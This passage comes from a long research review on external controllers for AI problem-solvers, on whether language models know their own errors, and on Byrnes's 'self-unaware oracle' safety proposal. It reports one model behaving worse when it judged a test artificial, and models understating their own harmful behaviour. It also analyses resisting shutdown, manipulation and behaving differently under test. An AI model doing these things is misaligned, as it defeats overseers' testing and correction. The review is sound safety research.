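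One commenter on the post thought it would be enough, though perhaps not necessary, for the machine to have no feedback loops containing information about itself. However, the commenter doubted that anyone could filter the data well enough. The commenter had worked at a company that removed personal details from its data to meet a European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people.

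Byrnes replied that he was relying on keeping facts about the machine's internal operations out of its model of the world, not on filtering. This would block one source of self-knowledge, but the machine could still learn about itself from news reports or recordings. Byrnes also wrote in a footnote that a self-unaware *agent*, unlike a system that only answers questions, would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to fit the model. The risk of a second copy of the self-model is therefore greater for a solver that acts in the world and observes the results.

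### Detaching the controller

Clark and Chalmers's remark about removing an external part suggests a test for whether the solver has a copy of the self-model. Researchers can detach the controller and check whether the solver still adapts its effort to the problem and predicts its own errors. Some solvers would never stop without a controller, so they should replace it with a generous limit that is the same for every problem.

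Suppose a solver with its controller attached writes 1,000 words on easy problems and 4,000 on hard ones. If it writes 3,000 on both after the controller is removed, the controller was responsible for the difference. If it writes 1,500 and 4,500, the solver can adjust its effort on its own. Researchers can test the solver's foresight by asking how likely it is to get each problem right and comparing its forecasts with its results. If the solver can't answer such questions, they can look for an internal signal that predicts its errors.

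A solver that passes both parts probably has its own performance model. One that adapts its effort but can't predict its errors may only have learned to write more for certain types of question. One that predicts its errors but doesn't adapt its effort has information that it isn't using to manage effort, though it could use it for something else.

A solver's effort can vary even if it has no self-model. A chess search, for example, takes longer to reach a given depth when there are more legal moves. One test is to compare the solver's predictions of its own errors with those of an outside predictor that sees only the problem and the solver's record on similar problems. If the outsider predicts the errors equally well, the solver may be responding to the problem and not to anything about itself.

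Failing the test doesn't prove that a solver lacks self-knowledge either, because the solver may have information that neither measurement detects. The test also covers only competence knowledge, so a solver could fail both parts and still represent which company built it.

Crafty's search would probably fail, since without its clock routine it would keep searching deeper in every position. The case of Wen and colleagues' solver is less clear, because it still ended its reasoning by itself when run without *MetaCtrl*, but the averages don't show whether it put its effort where it was most useful. De Sabbata and colleagues' models have no controller to detach, and they write less on easy questions.

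### Self-models that come from predicting other people

A solver may need a self-model for reasons other than managing its effort. According to the post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, self-models also arise from predicting agents who are trying to predict you. It describes a chess player who accidentally leaves a piece undefended. The opponent doesn't notice, and the player makes the next move quickly, pretending to be calm, because a long pause might alert the opponent. To do this, the player has to imagine how they look to the opponent.

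The post argues that training puts language models in a similar position. Developers reward a model for responses that people like, which favours models that can predict what users want, including what users expect of the model itself. A self-model would then develop even if no one intended it.

Its main evidence is Google DeepMind's research on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised that a test scenario was artificial. Gemini was more inclined to behave unethically when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or simulation in which bad behaviour was expected, and tended not to when it suspected a trap. This suggests that Gemini's beliefs about the experimenters' expectations influence its behaviour. It doesn't show that those beliefs came from learning to predict people. That would require comparing Gemini with a similar model that had no such training.

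The argument also depends on what the solver does. A program that proves theorems has no user to predict. A chess program predicts its opponent's moves, but the standard search method assumes only that the opponent will play the strongest reply, so the program doesn't need to model what the opponent thinks of it. A solver that negotiates or gives advice would have much more use for a model of how people see it.

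If the argument is right, an external controller will not remove this kind of self-model. The controller can decide when to stop, but the solver would still need to predict what people expect of it. Much of what it learned this way would be situational knowledge, which a performance model doesn't have to include. To prevent this self-model from forming, a designer would have to change the solver's task or training.

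### What controls the controller

A controller's own computation takes time that the solver could have used. By the reasoning of the relocation argument, using that time well requires information about the controller. A second controller could hold this information, but it would need a third, and so on without end. Alternatively, some controller could model itself, but then the design has moved the self-model it was supposed to avoid from the solver to that controller.

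Horvitz and Breese handle this by dividing the total time into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

The solver spends *t_e* working on the problem, the controller spends *t_m* planning how the solver should work, and deciding how long to plan takes *t_mm*. To finish as soon as possible, the controller should plan until another second of planning would save only one second of solving.

Suppose the solver in the earlier example has to reach 90 percent of a complete answer's value. Without planning, at a rate of 0.1, this takes 23.0 seconds. If each second of planning raises the rate by 0.05, the best split is 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 seconds of solving, 11.6 in total. The controller needs hardly any time to choose the split, because it only puts known numbers into a formula. Horvitz and Breese therefore treat this time, *t_mm*, as a small constant, 0.01 seconds in one of their examples.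 A step this short and constant doesn't need its own controller, so the regress stops. But someone had to derive the formula and measure the rates beforehand.

Many control problems have no such formula. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, gives the example of a newspaper company that has to divide its computing time among three cities. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. The company therefore can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the best five-hour plan.

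Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is *NP-complete*, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. It becomes easy if each extra hour brings less improvement than the one before. Real algorithms often don't meet this condition, for example because nothing improves during their set-up phase.

Choosing what to examine can be just as hard. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, but has time for only two tests. It should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, since copper is worth less than silver and finding it wouldn't change the robot's choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that problems of this type are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, even when one test per option is enough to settle its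 value. Choosing a series of tests to identify the robot's situation is, in general, at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes every NP-complete problem and probably harder ones. They take these results as evidence that the ideal policy is sometimes too hard to compute, not as an argument against metareasoning.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, study systems whose surroundings change while they plan, such as a drone that has to stay in the air. At each step, their controller either runs the solver a little longer or takes the action that the solver currently rates best. They prove that finding the best policy for the controller is at most polynomially harder than solving the original problem, which usually means the added difficulty is manageable.

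The best policy is still impractical to compute. To set up the controller's problem, Lin and colleagues' method lists every internal state the solver will pass through by running it to the end. The problem would then be solved before the controller decided whether it was worth working on. A perfect model of a solver may therefore take as much computation to run as the solver itself. This is a practical reason to keep the controller's model small rather than transfer all of the solver's self-knowledge to it.

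Lin and colleagues instead predict the solver's progress. They use a planning algorithm that keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of its current plan and lowers the limit as it works. The controller uses the limit's decline so far to estimate what another round of thinking would gain. This requires no training data or earlier measurements, because the information comes from monitoring the solver during the run. Sezener concludes more generally that some metareasoning can be better than either none or perfect metareasoning, since perfecting one level places a heavy burden on the level above.

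Russell and Subramanian remove the need for endless levels by changing what has to be optimal. I. J. Good's Type II rationality requires the best series of computations for each decision, and finding that series itself takes computation. *Bounded optimality* requires the best program for a given machine:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run

Here *V* is the average utility of the results when the machine runs the program in a range of environments *E*. The formula accounts for the time spent on control, because that time delays the program's actions. An extra level of control belongs in the program only if it improves the overall result. The best program may therefore contain a controller that nothing controls. *MetaCtrl* has this structure, since its controller reads the solver's work at paragraph breaks and no higher level adjusts that schedule.

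The definition specifies the best program without giving a method for finding it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold any of 2^(2^26) programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays the best chess. A designer or a training process has to search for a good one, and the formula doesn't include the computation this search takes. The regress doesn't force any part of the running machine to model itself, because the search can settle in advance how the top controller will behave. If the solver later changes, someone may have to repeat the search.

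## How much a solver knows about itself that an outsider cannot learn

A controller can learn about the solver from the solver's past results, which anyone who keeps a record can use. The solver might also have *privileged access*, which is information about itself that an outside observer cannot obtain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your expression, what you say or a medical measurement.

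Suppose a solver gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and the controller can have only 20 of the 100 checked. Checking 20 at random would catch four errors on average. Suppose that checking the 20 answers the solver doubts most would catch twelve. If checking the 20 that an outsider predicts are most likely to be wrong would also catch twelve, the system loses nothing by keeping the controller outside the solver. If it would catch only eight, the controller must either miss four more errors or get the missing information from inside the solver.

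Whether a solver's knowledge about itself is private depends on what the outsider receives. The outsider may receive only the question and the solver's record, or also the answer. It may even have direct access to the solver's *hidden states*, the numbers a language model computes between reading its input and choosing its next word.

### Predicting errors from past results

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether language models predict their own errors better than other models can predict them. Their largest pair was Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and a judge model marked the responses using the answer key. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 marked examples, either its own or the other model's, to predict with a yes or no whether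 a named model would answer correctly.

In one version, the predictor saw the question but no answer, like a controller that has to plan before the solver starts. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. These figures are not very informative, because Llama gets 78.3 percent of MMLU right and a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would do about as well.

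A better measure is the AUC, which is the probability that the predictor gives Llama a higher chance of success on a random question that Llama gets right than on a random question that Llama gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model whose results are predicted | AUC with Qwen predicting | AUC with Llama predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
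| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted both models' results better than the other model did, though its lead was larger on its own results. Averaged over the pair, self-prediction scored about 0.01 higher than prediction by the other model. Two pairs of smaller models showed differences of 0.005 and 0.009 in the same direction. If the models have any private information about themselves, it improves their predictions very little.

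When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen's AUC for predicting Llama's results rose to 0.875, while Llama's AUC for predicting its own rose only to 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers. A model that has the right answer can detect a wrong one without any information about the model that wrote it. They also had five small models judge one another's results with no training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It scored 0.822 on the results of Gemma3-4B, which scored only 0.587 on its own results.

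Records of other models' answers were more useful than self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models and compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers. The general predictor averaged 82.9 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.866, while the separate predictors averaged 80.7 percent and 0.825. It did better on all eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself. It had seen eight times as many examples as each separate predictor, but training the separate predictors for longer did not close the gap.

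The general predictor also worked on Phi-3-mini, a model it had never seen. Its accuracy was 80.0 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for a predictor trained on that model's own answers. The general predictor transferred less well to new questions. On a trivia test, its confidence was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues reduced this error to 3.1 points by recalibrating the predictor with a small sample of the new questions. Replacing the solver may therefore be easier than changing the problems it works on, which fits *MetaCtrl*'s success with solvers it had never controlled.

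Information about the particular solver still helped. When the predictor saw only the letter of the chosen answer, removing the solver's name lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 76.3 percent. But the predictor had used the solver's record to learn what the name implied, so this information, though specific to the solver, was available to an outsider.

These results suggest that external control is feasible, at least for predicting errors on questions like these, but they don't show that the solver lacks self-knowledge. A parent who knows that a child missed lunch may predict the child's hunger as accurately as the child can report it, but the child still feels hungry. Llama could likewise have detailed information about its own ability that happens to match what Qwen can infer from the record.

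### What agreement between models can hide

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like this can miss private information because models tend to fail on the same questions. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to read one property from a model's hidden states, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. The hidden states came from either the target or another model, after it had read the question and before it wrote anything.

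The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On full sets of factual questions, a model's own hidden states gave a clear advantage in predicting its results only for Gemma, and Gemma's hidden states were also the best for predicting the other models' results. In mathematics, a model's own hidden states gave no advantage for any of the three.

However, any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions. Suppose a probe reads only model B's hidden states and predicts perfectly when B will succeed. Applied to model A on 100 questions, its predictions would be right about 80 times, even though the probe has no information about A. They would be wrong on the other 20 or so, where only one of the models succeeds.

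Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where the two models' results differed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because one model succeeds whenever the other fails, and a probe could learn to reverse its predictions.

On this subset, the target's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. Probes on those states closed about 5 percent of the gap between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect AUC. The difference in AUC itself was smaller. In an extended test that added Qwen3-32B, it ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the factual datasets. Gemma had the largest advantage, but the figures imply an AUC of only about 0.53 with its own states and 0.50 with the best outside ones, which is no better than guessing. Using the best single layer instead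 of averaging over layers raised Gemma's advantage to 0.081. On the third dataset, Qwen3-32B had no advantage.

The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the retrieval of facts from memory. Whether a model can name a minor poet's birthplace depends on which facts it retained, and these are hard to predict using another model.

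In mathematics, the target's own states gave no consistent advantage even where the models disagreed. Each pair disagreed on at least 2,519 questions in the larger mathematics set, so a lack of data doesn't explain this. The difficulty of a calculation seems to depend mostly on the problem, which every model can read.

A controller probably loses less by staying outside the solver than the factual result suggests. It must handle all the questions, and on the full sets outside probes did about as well as inside probes for most models. The test on disagreements also disadvantages the outside probe, because anything it has learned about the other model's success misleads it about the solver's. Some of the gap may therefore reflect private information in the other model.

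The probe on the solver's own hidden states is also an outsider in one sense, because researchers trained it separately and then attached it to the solver, which reported nothing about itself. The probe's advantage comes from its access to the hidden states. An external controller could have the same advantage if its monitoring signal included them, but *MetaCtrl* reads only the solver's text.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the solver, but not that the solver uses it. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and suggest altering the hidden states to see whether the model's answers change as predicted.

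### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for privileged access in language models is older and comes from a different task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their response to a prompt without writing the response. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict "u" when asked for the second character of its response. Binder and colleagues trained each model on facts about its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

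Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. A difference in general ability can't explain these gaps, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

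Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predicting itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o's predictions partly kept up with the change in its behaviour, which a record such as Stockfish's clock routine does not do.

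One possible explanation is that the model simulates itself, working out its response internally and then reading off the property. If so, any controller with a copy of the solver's weights could gain the same advantage. The advantage would also be of limited use for control, because on such short tasks the controller could simply run the solver.

The method failed on the properties a controller would most need to predict. Models predicted the length of their own responses, and properties of longer texts such as film reviews, no better than a guesser who always chose the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent. Models share mistakes and a tendency to give way under pressure more than they share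 arbitrary details such as the second character of a free completion. That may be why Binder and colleagues found a large private advantage and Xiao and colleagues found hardly any.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model had an advantage in predicting its own behavior on a task closer to a controller's concerns. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and what the new answer would be. A trained Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B with the same training. Without training, Qwen got both right only 8.9 percent of the time, so just asking it was not enough to get at whatever information it had about its own computations.

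They also replaced part of Qwen's internal activity with activity from a different sentence and trained both Qwen and Llama to predict how this changed Qwen's output. Qwen scored 64.0 percent and Llama 54.1, even though Llama also received the replacement activity. Access to the solver's hidden states is therefore not always enough, because the outsider must also be able to interpret them.

A model closely related to the solver may be able to do this just as well. In a third task, models had to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a translation between the two Llama-3.1 models' hidden states. On this task, the advantage seems to come from similarity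 to the solver, so engineers could get much of it by building the controller from a related model.

A solver can also pass on private information in words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. Outside predictors forecast a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from those of the other models. This held for every family tested, including Gemma 3, whose models write no separate reasoning to consult.

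*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce self-reports that don't depend on the internal state they describe. Such reports can still be accurate. For instance, a solver might learn to infer its usual state from the wording of a question. Its reports would then be right until the state differed from what the wording suggested, which is when a controller would most need them. Researchers can prevent this by changing the internal state during training, so that only reports that reflect the change are correct.

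### Noticing a change inside

Changing a model's internal state can also test whether it uses information about itself without special training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activity that a word produced in various Claude models and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to a model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an "injected thought". With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

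In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous response. The model usually called the word an accident when asked about it. When he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states from before that response, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal activity to judge whether a response was its own, which a probe alone could not have shown.

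Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question how specific this ability is. They repeated the injection test on open models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, and added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported an injection anyway. When the models could choose between prompt tampering, internal-state tampering and no tampering, they still failed to tell the two kinds of tampering apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can detect an injection even when they cannot identify the injected concept.

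According to Singh and colleagues, privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its total internal activity passed a threshold. Its reports would be reliable and depend on private information, but the program would not represent its own states as such. This distinction matters a great deal for deciding whether a model introspects, but much less for building a controller, because a controller could use the threshold rule as a monitoring signal.

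Some apparent successes don't require private information. In one experiment, a model correctly identified its own *sampling temperature*, which sets how randomly it chooses words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work which found that the model's reports followed the style of the text it had just written, and that another model reading the same text could infer the temperature equally well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for grammar. Models' stated judgments about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

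### Self-prediction in larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are now small or old. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested three much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and six smaller ones. They measured how often each model did certain things under different conditions, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked for predictions of those rates. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and up to nine tests. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

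| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own past results | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

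Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and an outside model made better use of the same record. The stronger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but their self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models. Models also reported rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent, so a controller that relied on the solver's own account would receive a signal biased in the solver's favour.

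The ability test is closest to what a controller needs because it concerns how often a model answers correctly in each subject. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions of their own rates had a correlation of 0.43 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the average results of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in this test was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add little.

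Tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow were very different, with up to about 97 percent of the variation specific to the individual model. On one of these tests, other models' average behaviour did not predict the solver's (a correlation of −0.09), and the solver's own predictions reached only 0.11. An outside model given the solver's past results also failed to predict its behaviour (−0.12). A controller would gain little here from the solver's self-knowledge or its record in other situations, and would have to watch what the solver actually does. These results concern only what models can put into words, so they leave open whether the hidden states contain something more useful.

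*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) examines one such internal signal, the probability a model assigns to its own reply, in 26 models that answer questions about images. The signal carries information specific to the model, but it scored only 0.22 as a guide to which kinds of question to hand over to another system, while other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

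Reading a solver's hidden states does not guarantee better predictions either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied mistakes and other odd behaviour that arose in ordinary use in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. The mistake almost disappeared when the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Could an outside model have predicted this?

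Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, many such conversations and asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They also tested three tools that translate hidden states into words or labelled features, and none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Ashuach and colleagues' probes may have worked better because they were trained on labelled examples to predict one specific outcome, whereas these tools describe hidden states in general terms. A controller connected to a solver's hidden states would probably need to be trained as the probes were, on examples of the solver's successes and failures.

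Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour can improve its predictions about that behaviour but also changes the behaviour, so the model ends up partly describing how it used to behave. Training a controller instead of the solver avoids this side effect.

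## Which kinds of self-knowledge matter for safety

An external controller mostly needs competence knowledge, such as how often its solver gets a long division right. Safety researchers hope to prevent behaviours such as resisting shutdown or misleading readers by keeping the solver ignorant of itself, but these behaviours seem to depend on situational knowledge. If so, an engineer could move every performance figure into the controller without reducing the risk of these behaviours.

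In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes argues that a system cannot set out to manipulate people, deceive them or preserve itself unless it has situational knowledge, meaning that it knows about its own outputs and their effects. Suppose people ask his imagined oracle how scientists will probably cure cancer. A program searches the oracle's model of the world for the most probable scenario in which someone finds a cure, writes it to disk and stops. To slant that scenario on purpose, the oracle would need to know both "I am writing this to disk" and "people will read this and act on it". With that knowledge, it could connect its choices to events in the world and pick the choice that leads to the event it prefers.

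He proposes to block only the knowledge of outputs, by keeping facts about the machine's own operations out of its world model. He considers this a design problem similar to those in cybersecurity.

Answers could still be bad for other reasons. In one of Byrnes's examples, the most probable scenario in which "cancer is cured" is a plague that kills everyone. The next scenario sounds better, but its treatment also causes a plague, which the oracle left out as an irrelevant detail. Byrnes thinks operators could catch such cases by asking about side effects and rejecting very improbable scenarios, because the oracle's answers to follow-up questions might be mistaken but would not be manipulative.

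The oracle might also wrongly predict that the oracle in Mexico is manipulative, and then give a manipulative answer as its honest forecast of what that oracle will say. Byrnes considers this extremely unlikely, but as a precaution he would ask only about cures found by people with no access to an AI oracle.

### Selection and planning

Evolution has no knowledge of itself, yet it has produced organisms that protect themselves and compete for resources. A commenter raised this as a counterexample to Byrnes's argument. Byrnes replied that useful behaviour can arise through Level-1 or Level-2 optimization, which amount to selection and planning. In bacteria, for example, a helpful mutation appears by chance and spreads because its carriers leave more descendants. A person, by contrast, can do something helpful the first time because they foresaw the result.

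Planning to affect the world requires a system to represent its own actions and their effects. Selection requires only that actions with good results become more common, and DNA is enough of a record for that. Byrnes at first expected a self-unaware oracle to preserve itself no more often than chance. He later accepted that some selection through real-world effects always takes place, but maintained that only planning is unusually dangerous. He considers it astronomically unlikely that a program would by chance carry out a typical disaster scenario, such as seizing the power grid so that nobody can turn it off and then designing killer nanomachines.

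The commenter answered with an imaginary program that only tries to fill its memory with zeros. It happens upon a security flaw and starts overwriting other programs' memory. Then it finds that certain network requests return more zeros, so it floods the internet with those requests, and many steps later it is generating lethal radiation. The commenter also recalled a real program that won a competition by taking so much memory that its rivals on the same computer could not run, although it had no information about them.

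The real case is more convincing because it took only one lucky step. Selection can build a long sequence only if most steps bring some benefit on their own, and in the imaginary program every step towards catastrophe would have to yield more zeros. A planner can take many steps that don't help or even set it back, as long as the last one is worth it. This supports Byrnes's view that planning is more dangerous, but selection can still produce harmful behaviour within a few steps of what a system already does.

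Selection can also act on whole projects. Suppose 100 teams run prediction systems, and half of the systems happen to make forecasts that please their funders. If 90 percent of those systems and 60 percent of the others survive each year, about 30 of the first group and 4 of the second remain after five years. Nearly nine in ten survivors please their funders, although none of the systems has any information about funding. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera to the next, which worries nobody, but the commenter who had raised the point replied that cameras don't learn.

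A controller could have a similar effect on its solver. Suppose engineers keep training a solver on runs supervised by a controller that stops any run that seems stuck. Runs that look promising continue for longer and so reach more correct answers. Training then favours text that looks like progress, whether or not it is, and the solver becomes harder to stop even if it has no representation of the controller.

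### Whether anyone could build a self-unaware system

Another commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to make one. Byrnes sketched a method, which he admitted was unrealistic. It starts with a vast collection of possible world models, none of which contains an entry marked "me" or "my actions". A simple procedure gives them all equal probability, reads the data one bit at a time, and shifts probability towards the models that predicted each bit best. If one model gives every correct bit a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the first is about 58 times as probable as the second after ten bits.

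The weakness of this method is that a model can still represent a concept whose label has been left out. If representing one process in the world as the source of the model's own outputs helps prediction, the winning model may do so under another name, and checking labels would not reveal this. Neural networks are even harder to check because they have no labelled entries. Byrnes later wrote in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that nobody knows what calculations are happening in layer 100 of a 200-layer network.

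Another commenter thought Byrnes was really describing how to avoid building an *agent*, a system that chooses actions by their predicted consequences. An agent's model of the world has a variable for its own action, and the agent tries out different values to predict what would follow. A system that chooses its words by their predicted effects is an agent whether or not it stores the sentence "I am running on this computer", and storing that sentence would not turn a system without such a variable into an agent.

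On this account, situational knowledge is dangerous when a system uses it to choose actions. The same commenter doubted that non-agents would offer protection for long, because agents are so useful that somebody would soon build one around a powerful model of the world. Byrnes agreed that people would always explore riskier designs, but he thought an oracle that could invent technology would provide enough help to move on to other solutions. His safety argument doesn't extend to agents, since he expected a self-unaware agent to start modelling itself at once.

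### Why Byrnes moved on

About two weeks after the original post, Byrnes wrote in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) that keeping a system unaware of itself was "entirely unnecessary". He thought restrictions on training and use would be enough. Operators would fix the training data and its order in advance, freeze the system after training, and ask it only how people might solve a problem in a world without advanced AI.

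His reasoning concerned *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks. After each wrong prediction, it adjusts the network so that the right one would have been more likely. Each adjustment depends only on predictions the network has already made, so training doesn't reward a network for steering people towards data that will be easier to predict later. If a network happened to develop such a strategy, further training would be as likely to remove it as to keep it.

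Byrnes soon became less confident about this. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, published later the same month, he describes operators who ask a predictor to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it articles about that material. Suppose it gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4. The literature on pyrite is confusing, so the most likely pyrite article has only a 1 percent chance of coming next, while the most likely hematite article has a 5 percent chance. A predictor that looks for the most probable combination of answer and article compares 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 with 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and answers "hematite", so its answer depends partly on how predictable the next article will be.

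A commenter, interstice, pointed out that this is a reasoning error. The probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles add up to 1, so a predictor that chooses answers in proportion to their overall probability would still say "pyrite" 60 percent of the time. Byrnes accepted the logic but feared that practical systems would use shortcuts that lead to the error. A predictor can make this error only if it knows that its answer determines what it reads next, which is situational knowledge.

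His larger change of mind was about what kind of AI people would build. By 2021 he believed that human-level AI would probably require *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. *My AGI Threat Model* describes the design he expected, which combines a model of the world, a component that estimates how good each situation is, and a planner that chooses actions. The planner has to consider the system's own actions and their effects, so the system as a whole cannot be self-unaware.

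In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes also wrote that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He asked instead whether a program performs any step because of its effects outside the program. A robot that repeats a movement because it earned a reward does this even if it has no model of itself or of the world. Even a predictor with detailed information about its own processing might never do it. Byrnes imagined a predictor that has to predict its own internal activity as well as the next frame of a video. It could treat that activity as one more thing to predict, without trying to make it more predictable.

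One commenter doubted that training would reliably produce such a harmless predictor, because training tends to find simple programs and the simplest good predictor might plan in the real world even though training never rewarded that. Byrnes replied that a program unable to plan in the real world should be simpler still and would predict just as well. They disagreed about whether such planning is an additional part of a program or comes automatically with the ability to model the world and search for strategies. The exchange includes no experiment that settles this, and Byrnes said he was not very certain.

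### Four dangers compared

The two kinds of self-knowledge play different roles in the dangers that people hope to avoid.

| Danger | Situational knowledge | Competence knowledge | Can it arise with neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Necessary for planning it | Makes a plan more likely to succeed | Yes, through selection |
| Manipulation through predictions | Necessary for planning it | Not necessary | Yes, through feedback |
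| Behaving differently under test | Necessary for planning it | Not necessary | Yes, if tests look unusual |
| Overconfident error | Not necessary | Helps to prevent it | Yes |

*The Selfish Machine* distinguishes two reasons to expect AI systems to preserve themselves. One is that natural selection can act on software as well as on organisms. The other is that a capable planner with almost any goal would protect itself, because continuing to exist helps it achieve that goal. The second reason applies only to a system with situational knowledge. For example, a solver that aims to finish a proof has no reason to protect a computer unless it represents that computer as the thing producing the proof.

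Knowing that it solves nine proofs in ten within an hour would not give the solver that reason. But if it already knew that its operators planned to switch it off in half an hour, it could infer from the same figure that it would probably not finish in time. Competence knowledge, even if harmless alone, can therefore make a system with situational knowledge more dangerous.

A system needs only a cue to behave differently under test. Engine software could switch to a cleaner mode whenever the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, as happens on a test bench. The software has no information about itself, because the engineer who wrote it did the planning. A solver that worked out the same strategy for itself would have to know that people were testing it and that the results would affect what they did with it.

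Current models have at least part of this knowledge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised artificial test scenarios and tended to behave better when it suspected a trap. Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio lists the ability to recognise tests among the features of today's AI systems that disturb Bengio. Attaching a controller to such a model would not remove the knowledge.

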